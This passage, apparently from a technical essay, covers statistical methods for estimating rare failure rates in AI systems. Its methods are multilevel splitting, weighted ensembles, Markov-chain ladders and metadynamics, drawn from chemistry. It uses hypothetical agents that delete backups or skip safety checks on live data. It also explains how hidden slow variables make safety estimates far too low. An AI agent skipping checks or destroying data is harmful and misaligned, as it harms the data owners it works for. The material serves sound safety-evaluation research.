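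Lee and colleagues also quantify the effect of slow movement among runs that share the same values of the collective variables. They bound the relaxation within a window by a sum of three terms. The first depends on relaxation at fixed values of the collective variables, and the second on relaxation of those variables themselves. The third multiplies the constant for the second by the square of the constant for the first. If an omitted variable makes the constant for relaxation at fixed values ten times larger, the third term grows a hundredfold. The theorem also assumes independent samples in every window, which practitioners can only approximate by thinning their chains.

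Combining several measurements into one number can avoid part of the cost of extra variables, as Mori and colleagues did with their 45 angles.

The combination of variables sometimes has to follow a curve. Lechner and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial system whose path between two states, plotted in x and y, is shaped like a Z. The system moves forward along x, back while it crosses the barrier, then forward again. Pushing it along x or y alone makes it miss the true transition state. They measure progress by position along a curve through both variables, which they fit to data from simulated transitions.

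Knowing the order of the steps can also reduce the number of variables needed. Trizio and Parrinello studied a reaction in which one set of starting materials can form either of two products. In a simulation with two variables, neither product changed directly into the other, so they placed the three states along a single line, with the starting materials in the middle, and then needed only one variable.

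If an agent must gain permissions, then find the backups, then delete them, one number could similarly measure its progress. If the steps can happen in any order, or the agent can lose the data in some unrelated way, that number will again be the same for partial runs with very different committors.

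## Splitting promising partial runs

An evaluator can also let the unaltered model draw every token and use a score only to decide where to spend computing time. The evaluator starts many runs, pauses them partway, copies those that seem closer to failure and drops some of the others. Each run has a weight, the share of probability it represents, and copies split the weight of the original. If a partial run with a weight of 0.01 becomes five copies, each copy has a weight of 0.002, so a failure in one of them adds 0.002 to the estimated rate.

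### Six stages of one in ten

Suppose every failing run passes through six stages, the last of which is the failure itself. If a run has a 0.1 probability of reaching the first stage, and the same probability of reaching each later stage from the one before, the failure rate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶.

The evaluator can estimate each factor separately. They start n runs and count how many reach the first stage, then continue n copies in total of the successful runs and count how many reach the second, repeating this for each later stage. The estimate is the product of the six fractions. Each fraction has a squared relative error of 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n, so the product has a squared relative error of about 54/n. Reaching a relative error of 10% therefore takes 5,400 partial runs per stage, or 32,400 in all, compared with 10⁸ complete runs for plain counting.

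The exact number of stages matters little. Three stages, each with a pass probability of 0.01, would take about 89,000 partial runs in total, and nine stages, each with a pass probability of about 0.22, would take 29,500.

This calculation treats the partial runs at each stage as independent draws from all the runs that reach it. Copies are not independent, because they share a beginning. This doesn't matter if all partial runs at a stage have the same committor (the chance of ending in failure), because it then makes no difference which ones the evaluator copies. If the committors differ, the estimate depends on whether the few beginnings most likely to lead to failure happened to be sampled early. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator can recognise the stages.

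### From multilevel splitting to weighted ensembles

Statisticians call this procedure multilevel splitting, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) traces it to Kahn and Harris in 1951. In practice, the stages are hard to choose in advance. If a stage is too hard to reach, no run gets there and the estimate is zero.

Later versions set the levels from the runs' scores. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) dates these versions to the 2000s and lists several names for them. Au and Beck published one in 2001, called subset simulation, for estimating small failure probabilities. Cérou and Guyader called theirs adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats the two as the same method.

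*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2015) describes a form in which the evaluator completes n runs and records the highest score each one reached. The evaluator then removes the run with the lowest maximum. To replace it, the evaluator copies a better run up to the point where that run first passed the removed run's maximum, then continues the copy with fresh random choices. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/n, and the process stops when every run has passed the final level.

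*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) studies a version in which every replacement is an exact, independent draw from the runs above the current level. With n initial runs and a failure rate of p, the squared relative error is then about ln(1/p)/n. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a 10% error takes about 1,400 initial runs and 19,000 replacements, which is somewhat fewer runs than the six fixed stages need.

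Some problems have no partial runs to continue, such as those where the random quantity is a whole picture. A copy of a picture is identical to the original, so the evaluator has to change each copy with a Markov chain that rejects any change taking it below the current level. This brings back the problem of slow relaxation. Copies of a language model's partial run don't need this step, because the model's random sampling makes their continuations differ.

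In an early AI application, Webb and colleagues' *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to image classifiers. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper estimated how often a safety score crosses a threshold, using intermediate scores as levels. The randomness lies in the input, since the classifier itself makes no random choices. A year later, Norden and colleagues used splitting to estimate the failure probability of self-driving policies.

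The weighted ensemble is a related method from chemistry, which Huber and Kim introduced in 1996 to simulate proteins meeting and binding. It sorts partial runs into bins and keeps some runs in every occupied bin, so a run that looks unpromising early on is more likely to leave descendants. The bins don't need an order, whereas multilevel splitting has to rank the runs.

### The procedure for language models

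Liu and colleagues adapted the weighted ensemble to language models. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Start N runs from the same request, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the model extend every run to the next checkpoint, a set number of tokens later.
3. Sort the partial runs into bins and add up the weight in each bin.
4. Give every occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill each place by drawing a run from that bin with probability proportional to its weight, allowing repeats.
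5. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the runs that now fill it.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the answers are complete, then add up the weights of the failures.

Suppose 100 runs reach the first checkpoint, where 90 look ordinary and 10 look suspicious. The two bins have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 50 runs continue from each. Each ordinary run now has a weight of 0.018, and each suspicious run has a weight of 0.002. The model will write five times as many continuations of suspicious beginnings as it would without splitting, and each will count a fifth as much.

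### Why the estimate is right on average

The proof follows one quantity through the procedure. If run i has weight wᵢ and committor gᵢ, let

S = Σ wᵢ gᵢ, summed over all runs

At the start, every run is empty, so its committor is the failure rate p. The weights add up to 1, so S equals p. At the end, a run's committor is 1 if it failed and 0 if it did not, so S is the estimate. The remaining step is to show that neither extending the runs nor resampling them changes S on average.

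Extending a run leaves its weight alone, and the committor of a partial run is the average of the committors of its possible extensions. For resampling, take a bin with total weight W and n places. Each place goes to run i with probability wᵢ/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the bin's average contribution afterwards is

n × Σ (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) × gᵢ = Σ wᵢ gᵢ

This equals what the bin contributed before. The number of places cancels, and the argument does not depend on how the evaluator formed the bins. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of runs and any binning, including bins chosen after looking at the partial runs. The only restriction is that bins and places may not depend on what happens after the checkpoint. Zhang, Jasnow and Zuckerman proved the general result for weighted ensembles in 2010.

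Bréhier and colleagues prove the same for adaptive multilevel splitting with any score, but small departures from the algorithm's rules can make the estimate badly wrong. In one test, a faulty version replaced exactly one run at a time, even when several tied for the lowest maximum score. Its estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻¹², about 86 times below the true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Ties would be common with a judge that gives only five different scores.

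*Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) explains that existing implementations of splitting are generally biased for physical systems, because a computer has to approximate their continuous motion. A language model generates one token at a time, so the evaluator can sample its runs without that approximation.

### What the bins have to separate

The choice of bins affects how much the estimate scatters. Liu and colleagues split its variance into two sums:

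Var(p̂) = E[Σ wᵢ² Uᵢ] + E[Σ W_b² V_b / n_b]

The sum on the left covers every run at every extension, and Uᵢ is the variance of the run's committor across its possible extensions to the next checkpoint. The sum on the right covers every bin at every resampling, and V_b is the variance of the committors within bin b. If all runs in a bin have the same committor, V_b is zero and resampling that bin adds no error. A sorting variable therefore only has to put runs with different committors in different bins, and doesn't have to predict the committor.

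The earlier mixture, in which 99% of the partial runs had a committor of 10⁻⁴ and 1% had a committor of 0.1, shows how much the choice of bins matters. If the evaluator resamples these runs once, with each kind in its own bin and given half the places, the weighted ensemble needs 28% as many runs as plain counting for the same accuracy. If both kinds share one bin, it needs 9% more runs than plain counting, because copying and dropping runs at random adds noise without directing effort towards the dangerous ones. Each further checkpoint with uninformative bins can add more noise.

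The variance is lowest when each bin's share of the places is proportional to its total weight times the standard deviation of its runs' committor values at the next checkpoint. In the example, this rule would give the dangerous bin 23% of the places, and the method would need 24% as many runs as plain counting. The evaluator does not know these standard deviations in advance, so the simpler rule of equal places is reasonable, though not quite the best.

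### Toxic stories

In their main test, Liu and colleagues prompted TinyStories-33M, a small story-writing model, with an opening about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet. A classifier scored the completions for toxicity. From about a million plain samples, they estimated a failure rate of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵.

They tried several ways of sorting. One used the toxicity score of the text so far. Another assigned bins at random. The hybrid versions began with the model's internal activations, putting partial runs with similar activations in the same bin, and switched to the toxicity score at the eighth checkpoint. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and Liu and colleagues report 40 repeats. (The shares of zero estimates in the table correspond to 34.)

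| Sorting variable | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Estimates of zero | Final runs that failed | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38× |
| Random bins | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18× |
| Layer 4, all tokens, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16× |
| Layer 3 and final layer, last token, then score | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 53.8% | 2.02× |
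| Layer 3, last token, then score | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 54.0% | 1.01× |

The gain is the number of plain samples that would give the same accuracy, divided by the number used. Even the best gain is modest. The best hybrid would need about 3.7 million samples for a 10% error, compared with 8.1 million for plain counting, and a single estimate from it still has a standard deviation larger than the failure rate. Yang and colleagues report an average gain of more than 800× for rare single tokens, even with training included, but their events were simpler and much rarer.

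Sorting by the toxicity score alone was worse than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the score measuring how toxic the text already is. The first few words of a story that will turn toxic may look like those of any other story, so early bins mix runs with very different committors. The activations can carry information about how the text will continue.

Yet the score-only version ended with the highest share of failures, and its effective sample size was 751, almost the same as the best hybrid's 752. These figures can mislead because they describe the final runs without accounting for shared ancestry. If most of the failures descend from a few early partial runs, they repeat much of the same information. Bréhier and colleagues show an extreme case in which all 20 final runs descend from two ancestors. An evaluator should therefore judge accuracy by repeating the whole procedure,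 not by counting the failures it produces once.

The table makes the comparison between methods look more certain than it is. The reference rate is based on 13 failures, so its standard error is about 28%. Averaging 40 repeats of the best hybrid still leaves an error of about 26%. Liu and colleagues report that the average estimates of the three hybrids were within 1% to 4.3% of the reference, while those of two proposal-based methods were off by 10.5% and 34.7%, but noise this large could produce all of these differences. The standard deviations are better evidence for the hybrids than the averages are. However, the hybrids were selected from a larger set of versions, and 40 repeats can easily miss the rare, very large estimates that would raise a standard deviation.

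### Harmful requests and changed definitions

Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on StrongREJECT requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate and 10,000 plain samples for each reference rate. For Llama, three categories had reference rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. The hybrid's average estimates were 14%, 16% and 26% away from these, compared with 32%, 46% and 61% for score-only sorting, so the activations helped here too. Angell and colleagues' method and another proposal-based method were further off than the hybrid in every category.

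These failures are not rare, though. In the two more common categories, 1,024 plain samples would contain about 27 and 39 failures, respectively. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, plain counting would have done about as well as the hybrid in one of these categories and slightly better in the other. In the 0.25% category, the hybrid's spread was less than half that of plain counting, but each figure comes from only five repeats.

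The hybrids have a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. Liu and colleagues sampled stories with a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused them with a threshold of 3, which raised the reference rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The hybrids' estimates stayed within about 2% of the new reference, while those of the two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low.

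The proposal-based methods concentrated on the original failures, so they rarely produced the newly included ones. Suppose the new failures make up a share ρ of the total failure probability under the wider definition, and the old proposal produces them with probability η. With N samples, the squared relative error is then at least (ρ²/η − 1)/N, a bound that grows without limit as η approaches zero. The weighted ensemble's weights remain valid because every token came from the original model. However, bins designed for one kind of failure may group runs poorly for another.

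An outside evaluator who cannot see the activations could sort by the score, or by a separate model's representation of the text. Copying a partial run is harder with an agent, because the copy needs its own version of every file and account that the agent has changed.

### Right on average, usually too low

Like importance sampling in the two-route example, splitting can be unbiased and still give a misleading answer nearly every time. Bréhier and colleagues show this with a particle that moves randomly over a landscape with two deep valleys, joined by an upper and a lower channel. They estimate the chance that the particle reaches the far valley before falling back into the near one. At the lowest temperature for which they give detailed results, this chance is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, and roughly three quarters of it comes from paths through the upper channel.

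They used adaptive multilevel splitting with 100 runs and repeated the procedure six million times for each score. When the score was the distance from the starting valley, about half of the successful repeats found only the upper channel and about half found only the lower one, and the estimates were broadly similar in size.

Using horizontal position as the score, which seems just as natural, gave very different results. About 99% of the successful repeats found only the lower channel, and their estimates averaged 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹, less than a third of the true value. About one in 2,500 found only the upper channel, and their estimates averaged 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than 2,000 times too high. This is probably because runs in the upper channel are rare but much closer to succeeding than lower-channel runs at the same horizontal position, so their scores are too low and the procedure usually drops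 them.

Over all six million repeats, the two scores gave average estimates of 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹, as the theorem requires. But an evaluator who used horizontal position as the score and repeated the procedure 100 times would have only about a 4% chance of seeing one of the huge estimates. Without one, the repeats would mostly agree on a value that was far too low, and the confidence interval would exclude the true value.

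Specialists call this apparent bias. Bréhier and colleagues recommend repeating the estimate with different scores. Every score gives the right answer on average, so confidence intervals that do not overlap are a sign of too few repeats. At a still lower temperature, the intervals for their three scores did not overlap even after six million repeats. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because runs guided by two different scores can both miss the same route.

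If a Markov chain always stops before leaving the kind of run it started in, its estimate has the wrong expected value, and averaging more such chains does not correct it. Splitting starts every repeat from the beginning of a run, where the original model has its usual chance of taking each route. A poor collective variable therefore increases the number of repeats splitting needs but does not change the value their average approaches. When the evaluator cannot run that many repeats, splitting gives a stable estimate that is too low, as the Markov chain does.

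## How hidden slow variables bias the estimate

The bias acts directly on the score, so the score changes quickly. A factor it does not act on changes only as fast as the sampler's ordinary moves allow, and may still have its starting value when sampling ends. If that factor affects how easily runs reach high scores, the windows contain the wrong mixture of its values. The windows still join smoothly because they are matched only by score, so the evaluator gets a wrong rate with a narrow error bar.

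### A ladder that stays in one state

Suppose an agent has to run a series of safety checks before it changes a company's data. A run's score is the number of checks the agent skips, and a run fails if the score is at least twelve. In nearly every run, the agent's first message describes the data as live (state A). In one run in a thousand, it describes the data as a disposable test copy (state B).

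In state A, the chance of skipping at least n checks is 10⁻ⁿ, so each further skip has a probability of 0.1. In state B the chance is 10^(−n/2), or about 0.32 for each further skip. The true rate of reaching level n is therefore

P(n) = 0.999 × 10⁻ⁿ + 0.001 × 10^(−n/2)

| Checks skipped (at least) | Contribution of state A | Contribution of state B | True rate | Share of these runs in state B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
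| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9% |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 8 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 91% |
| 12 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 99.9% |

State B accounts for very little of the rate among ordinary runs, half of it at six skipped checks, and almost all of it at twelve.

Suppose the evaluator uses twelve windows, numbered 0 to 11. Window k contains the runs that skip at least k checks, and the sampler measures what share of them skip at least one more. The sampler starts from an ordinary run, which is almost certainly in state A, and rewrites later parts of the run but never the first message. Every window then gives a share of 0.1, and multiplying the twelve shares gives a failure rate of 10⁻¹², which is one thousandth of the true rate.

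The usual figures would look good. With 10,000 independent samples per window, the relative error is about 10%, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.8 × 10⁻¹² to 1.2 × 10⁻¹². Neighbouring windows overlap by 0.08 to 0.09, well above the 0.03 rule of thumb.

Comparing the ladder with ordinary runs would not help much either. In a million ordinary runs, about 110 skip at least four checks and about 13 skip at least five, while the ladder predicts 100 and 10. Both differences are within normal scatter. About a thousand of the million runs are in state B, but the evaluator has no reason to separate them from the rest. Adding the ordinary runs to the pool does not correct the estimate, because the weights in MBAR depend only on a run's score, not on its state.

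### Going up and coming down

An evaluator who already has an example of the failure could start at the top of the ladder and work down. If the example came from the unaltered agent, it is almost certainly in state B. A sampler that stays in state B finds a share of 0.32 in every window, and the product of these shares is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times too high. The estimates from the two directions differ by a factor of a million, although both use the same windows and sampler.

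When a result depends on the direction of travel like this, chemists call it hysteresis. It also occurs if the sampler does eventually change state but does so late. Suppose it is in state A in all windows below k and in state B from window k upwards. The estimate is then

10⁻ᵏ × 10^(−(12−k)/2) = 10^(−6−k/2)

This is correct only if k is 6, the level at which the two states contribute equally. A sampler going up tends to stay in state A too long. If it switches to state B at level 8, the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰. A sampler coming down tends to stay in state B too long, and if it switches to state A at level 4, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The faster the sampler switches states, the closer the two estimates are.

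*Making the best of a bad situation* (2019) shows hysteresis in a simple model, a particle moving on a surface with two valleys. The particle's position has two coordinates, x and y, but the simulation uses metadynamics only along x. Because the crossing also depends on y, penalties build up in the first valley beyond what the crossing should need, until the particle escapes by a higher path. The excess then keeps the particle from returning until enough penalties have built up in the second valley, a delay visible in a plot of x over time. Well-tempered metadynamics, which adds smaller and smaller penalties, removes the hysteresis only as the simulation becomes very long.

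### How long the sampler needs

We can calculate how much of the starting state remains in an average over a run. Suppose a chain starts in state A and switches at random between A and B, with a relaxation time of t steps. If the correct share of B is π, the expected share after s steps is π(1 − e^(−s/t)). Averaging this over a run of T steps, and dividing by π, gives the share of B in the samples as a fraction of its correct value:

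1 − (t/T)(1 − e^(−T/t))

The table gives this fraction for several run lengths. The last two columns apply it to the agent, assuming that many chains start afresh in state A in every window and that the relaxation time is the same throughout.

| Run length | State B as a share of its correct value | Average estimate of the failure rate | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 relaxation times | 5% | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 580 |
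| 1 relaxation time | 37% | 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | 34 |
| 10 relaxation times | 90% | 6.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 |
| 100 relaxation times | 99% | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.05 |

Even sampling for ten relaxation times leaves state B 10% short in a single window. These shortfalls multiply across the ladder of windows, so the final estimate is 37% too low.

Running more chains does not change these averages, because every chain starts in the same state. Discarding early samples helps only a little. For a run of one relaxation time, discarding the first tenth raises the share of B from 37% to 40% of its correct value. The average can also be a poor guide to what an evaluator would see. In a run of 0.1 relaxation times near the top of the ladder, about nine chains in ten never leave state A.

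The relaxation time in a real ladder would probably differ between windows. For example, a sampler might cut the run at one of 100 points, chosen at random, and let the agent continue from there. Only one proposal in 100 redraws the first message, and it redraws the rest of the run too. In window k, the sampler accepts the new run only if the agent again skips at least k checks, which has probability P(k). The relaxation time of the hidden state is therefore about 100/P(k) steps, or 10,000 steps in window 2, 97,000 in window 3, 50 million in window 6 and about 30 billion in window 11.

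With 40,000 steps per window, the sampled mixture would start to lag the correct one around window 3, where only 3% of the runs should be in state B. Ten chains would usually include none in that state, and in higher windows they would have almost no chance of finding it. To change the first message near the top of the ladder, the sampler has to produce a very high-scoring run from scratch, which the ladder was supposed to avoid.

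### Hidden barriers in molecules

Molecules often have slow factors of this kind because parts of them rotate. A rotation may have two stable positions separated by a barrier, and pushing the molecule along some other variable does not lower that barrier. *Crystal Polymorph Search in the NPT Ensemble via a Deposition/Sublimation Alchemical Path* describes these barriers as hidden and perpendicular to the biased path. The study searches for the crystal forms a drug molecule can take by moving molecules back and forth between vapour and crystal. Metadynamics removes the barriers along that path, but a flexible molecule may have a different shape in each crystal form, and to change shape it has to cross barriers in its own rotations.

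*Free Energy Calculations using a Swarm-Enhanced Sampling Molecular Dynamics Approach* calculates the free-energy difference between two states of butane, a chain of four carbon atoms. The correct answer is zero regardless of the barrier to rotation within the molecule, but the standard calculations moved further from zero as the researchers raised the barrier, because the rotation was slow. When they used a group of linked simulations to push the molecule over the barrier, the calculated difference returned to zero for barriers of up to 6 kilocalories per mole. At room temperature, a barrier of that height makes the top roughly 25,000 times less probable than the bottom.

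Orthogonal-space sampling is meant to bias the hidden variable even when researchers don't know what it is. Zheng, Chen and Yang introduced a version in 2008, the orthogonal space random walk. It adds a second bias along the generalized force, which is the rate at which the molecule's energy changes as the chosen variable changes. If a rotation affects this force, making the force vary more widely also makes the molecule more likely to rotate. The crystal study combines this idea with metadynamics.

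The method depends on a link between the force and the hidden variable. *Polymorphism at 129 dictates metastable conformations of the human prion protein*, a simulation study of the protein involved in prion diseases, reports that orthogonal-space methods can overcome hidden barriers only when the hidden variables are strongly coupled to the chosen ones. In the agent example, the coupling would be the difference between a 0.1 and a 0.32 probability of skipping the next check. An evaluator could estimate this probability for each partial run by continuing the run many times. Using the estimate as a second collective variable might separate the two states even if nobody had read the first messages, although this is an untested extrapolation from chemistry.

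### Waiting times from metadynamics

A hidden slow variable also distorts estimates of how long a molecule takes to change from one state to another. *From Metadynamics to Dynamics* (Tiwary and Parrinello, 2013) shows how to recover the ordinary waiting time from a simulation that metadynamics has accelerated. Each nanosecond the simulated molecule spends at a point with penalty V, in units of thermal energy, counts as eⱽ nanoseconds of ordinary time, or about 148 when V is 5.

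The correction assumes that the crossing takes much less time than the wait before it, that the molecule fully explores its current valley while it waits, and that the simulation adds no penalty near the top of the barrier. Adding penalties only occasionally makes the last condition likely to hold, because the molecule will usually cross between two additions. Chemists call this version infrequent metadynamics. According to *Transition rates, survival probabilities, and quality of bias from time-dependent biased simulations* (2021), it recovers the correct rate if the collective variables are ideal and the top of the barrier stays free of penalties.

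A poor variable breaks these assumptions. If the molecule has to wait for a hidden rotation before it can cross, the penalties keep accumulating during the wait without speeding up the rotation. If the penalty has already reached 5 and the rotation takes another nanosecond, the correction counts that nanosecond as at least 148 nanoseconds. This makes the estimated waiting time too long and the estimated rate too low.

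Blumer, Reuveni and Hirshberg (2024), in *Short-Time Infrequent Metadynamics for Improved Kinetics Inference*, measured this error in a two-dimensional model with two states. The average waiting time in 1,000 ordinary simulations was about 110 nanoseconds. Infrequent metadynamics with a good variable and ten penalties per nanosecond gave an estimate of 119 nanoseconds. When they rotated the variable 56 degrees away from the good one and added 200 penalties per nanosecond, the estimate rose to 579. With the good variable and 1,000 penalties per nanosecond, it was 953, so adding penalties too quickly can do as much harm as choosing a poor variable.

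The error was much larger for alanine dipeptide, the small test molecule described earlier. In a vacuum, the molecule takes about 3.5 microseconds on average to change between its two stable forms. Biasing the angle φ gave accurate estimates even with frequent penalties, but biasing only ψ, which leaves φ as a hidden slow variable, gave estimates that were off by more than a factor of 1,000 at the highest speeds.

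Blumer and colleagues also varied the number of simulations in the two-dimensional model from 10 to 500. The error from the poor variable barely changed, so more data would only have made the evaluator more confident in the wrong value.

Using only the early crossings recovers much of the lost accuracy. Few penalties have accumulated when a molecule crosses early, so the correction is small and the distribution of short waiting times is still right. In ordinary simulations of a simple barrier, the chance of crossing per unit of time is constant, so the logarithm of the share of molecules that have not yet crossed falls in a straight line. The method fits this line to the early data and takes the rate from its slope. In one test with ψ as the variable, it gave 3.4 microseconds, close to the true value, while the standard analysis gave a value about ten times too high. Over the whole range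 of speeds, the method's errors for ψ reached about a factor of ten.

Hidden slow variables can make a rate look too high or too low. *Nucleation rates from small scale atomistic simulations and transition state theory* (2021) compares infrequent metadynamics with transition state theory for the formation of droplets or crystals. With a poor variable, infrequent metadynamics underestimates the rate, while transition state theory gives an upper bound and tends to overestimate it, as it did for the ion pairs. In the agent example, the direction of the error depended on which state the sampler started in. An evaluator who suspects a hidden variable therefore cannot simply add a safety factor in one direction.

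### Chains over text

There is less evidence of this problem in language models than in molecular systems. The language-model evidence comes mostly from Dorman and colleagues, who describe two ways in which their Markov chains moved slowly.

One problem, mentioned earlier, is that chains tend to get stuck in highly repetitive text under a strong bias. Some chains also stayed at a single text with an extreme score, because the acceptance rule makes large drops in score very unlikely. With a bias strength of 1, for example, a chain accepts a move from a text at the cap of 15 to one with an index of 2 with probability e⁻¹³, or about two in a million. Rewriting only the last few words is more likely to be accepted. But once a story has repeated a syllable 30 times, the model will probably keep repeating it, so these rewrites change the text very little.

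This resembles the agent example if a window contains more than one kind of text, such as repeated syllables and long but meaningful sentences. The proportion of each kind would then depend on which kind each chain happened to enter first. Dorman and colleagues did not measure these proportions, so we do not know how much the stuck chains changed their estimates.

The other slow factor is the opening of the text, which their sampler seldom changes. In a story, the opening might settle who the hero is or what problem they face. For an agent, it might settle how the agent interprets the task, as in the example. Dorman and colleagues argue convincingly from how the sampler works that early tokens change slowly, but they do not identify a particular feature of the opening that distorted a probability.

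Their experiment also could not have revealed hysteresis, because they ran every ladder from weak bias to strong. The Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, might not have revealed a hidden state either. They accepted values below 1.1, which mean that the chains agree closely, but chains will also agree if they all begin in the same hidden state and stay there.

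Yang and colleagues ran the test mentioned earlier, in which the same method found no events rarer than about 10⁻⁵. They chose five tokens and estimated the chance that each would appear in a ten-token output from GPT-2 Small. The collective variable was the average log-probability that also guides their own method, so it should have helped. They ran ten chains through ten bias strengths, from 0.1 to 1, with 1,219 steps per chain at each strength, and added 6,090 ordinary samples, which made about 128,000 texts for each event.

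| True rate | Share of sampled texts with the event | Estimate from the chains |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 0 |

Yang and colleagues' own method, Iterative Unalignment, found all five events and estimated each one's rate to within a factor of 1.6. They report that the chains used 38% more computing time than training an altered model and drawing 128 samples from it. They also warn that chains can miss an event completely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test.

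The researchers were testing a rival method and used the same bias strengths for every event, without tuning them. Their results do not show that the chains got stuck. The bias made the most common event only 1.7 times more frequent, and the next one 5.8 times. If it had also made the third event 5.8 times more frequent, 128,000 texts would have contained 1.3 occurrences on average, so finding none would not be surprising. For the two rarest events, the expected numbers would have been 0.09 and 0.01, so even a sampler that moved freely between all kinds of text would probably have found neither.

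Stuck chains are also a less likely explanation because the outputs are short. With ten tokens, about one proposal in ten redraws the whole output, and the sampler rejects few proposals when the bias is weak. With a stronger bias, the chains might have found the rarer events or become trapped.

However, Yang and colleagues did not choose an unusually weak bias. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a bias of up to about 0.1 usually works well when the most extreme scores are around 10, though they recommend experimenting in each case. The average log-probabilities of such rare tokens are of similar magnitude, so Yang and colleagues used a much stronger bias than suggested. Their test shows that the published recipe can fail completely on rare events, but not whether a hidden slow variable was responsible.

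The comparison with molecules has therefore been only partly demonstrated for language models. The arithmetic of the two-state chain applies to any Markov chain, including one that moves through texts, and researchers have seen such chains get stuck. But neither paper includes an equivalent of the butane test, which would mean slowing one known factor and measuring how the estimate moves away from a known rate. Token events would suit such a test because their true rates are easy to calculate and an evaluator could choose an event that depends strongly on the opening words.

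### Independent samples

Drawing each run separately from an altered model avoids the relaxation problem, because every run begins with a new first message and inherits no hidden state from the run before it. This method can instead suffer from poor coverage. In the example of the agent with two routes to deleting the data, if the altered agent skips many more checks but still describes the data as a test copy in only one run in a thousand, most of its failures will be in state A, although most of the original agent's failures are in state B.

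The two problems also need different remedies. If a chain is slow to change state, running it for longer brings the average closer to the right value. An altered model with poor coverage already gives the right average over many repeated experiments, but the evaluator still needs either more independent runs or a better alteration. Running each test for longer doesn't apply in this case, because the runs have no order.

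The altered model can still carry the effects of its training history. Yang and colleagues describe how training may favour a few kinds of failure that it finds early and make the others less likely. The others then appear in fewer of the batches that guide the next round of training, so they become even harder to find. When the penalty on uneven weights was too weak, the altered model concentrated on the texts that the search signal favoured most, and the estimates were far too low. The final runs are independent, but they all come from a model whose early training may have all but ruled out some kinds of failure.

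Copying promising partial runs can also limit the sample to a few openings too soon. Yang and colleagues tested one such method, twisted sequential Monte Carlo, on ten rare token events. It repeatedly looked two tokens ahead, scored the possible continuations, and copied the partial runs with the best scores. On average, it was only 0.87 times as efficient as plain sampling. The copies came to share a few openings, and later steps could not recover the ones the method had dropped.

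### Three kinds of time

Whether a variable is slow depends on how time is measured, and evaluations of AI systems involve at least three measures. The first is the number of sampler steps, each of which may rewrite part of a finished run. The second is the number of tokens or turns within a run. The third is the calendar time during which people use the system.

In an ordinary molecular simulation, each new sample is the state of the molecule a moment later, so a barrier that makes the molecule slow to change also makes the sampling slow. For language models, how fast a variable changes during a run doesn't determine how fast it changes from one sample to the next. The agent's first message, for example, never changes during a run. It is a hidden slow variable only when the samples come from a Markov chain that rewrites the endings of runs, because the chain very rarely changes the first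 message, whereas independent runs each generate a new one.

Bonati, Piccini and Parrinello (2021), in *Deep Learning the Slow Modes for Rare Events Sampling*, make the same point mathematically. They describe a simulation by a set of patterns, or modes, that decay at different speeds. Over a time τ, the ith mode shrinks by a factor of

e^(−τ/tᵢ)

where tᵢ is its relaxation time. The modes with the longest relaxation times are the ones that most need a bias. But these times depend on how the sampler moves as well as on the distribution it samples from, so two samplers aimed at the same distribution can have different slow modes. A list of slow variables for one text sampler may therefore be wrong for another. A sampler that could rewrite the middle of a text while keeping both ends, for instance, would be slow in different ways from one that rewrites only endings.

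A factor can also change slowly within a run. Suppose an agent occasionally stops following one of its instructions, and the share of agents in this condition settles over about 1,000 turns. If every agent starts out following the instruction, the earlier formula applies with turns in place of sampler steps. The share of its time that a 100-turn test spends in the bad condition would be 5% of the share in a very long run. This error can arise even when the sampler works perfectly, because the evaluator has measured the failure rate for short runs, and applying it to long ones changes the target distribution.

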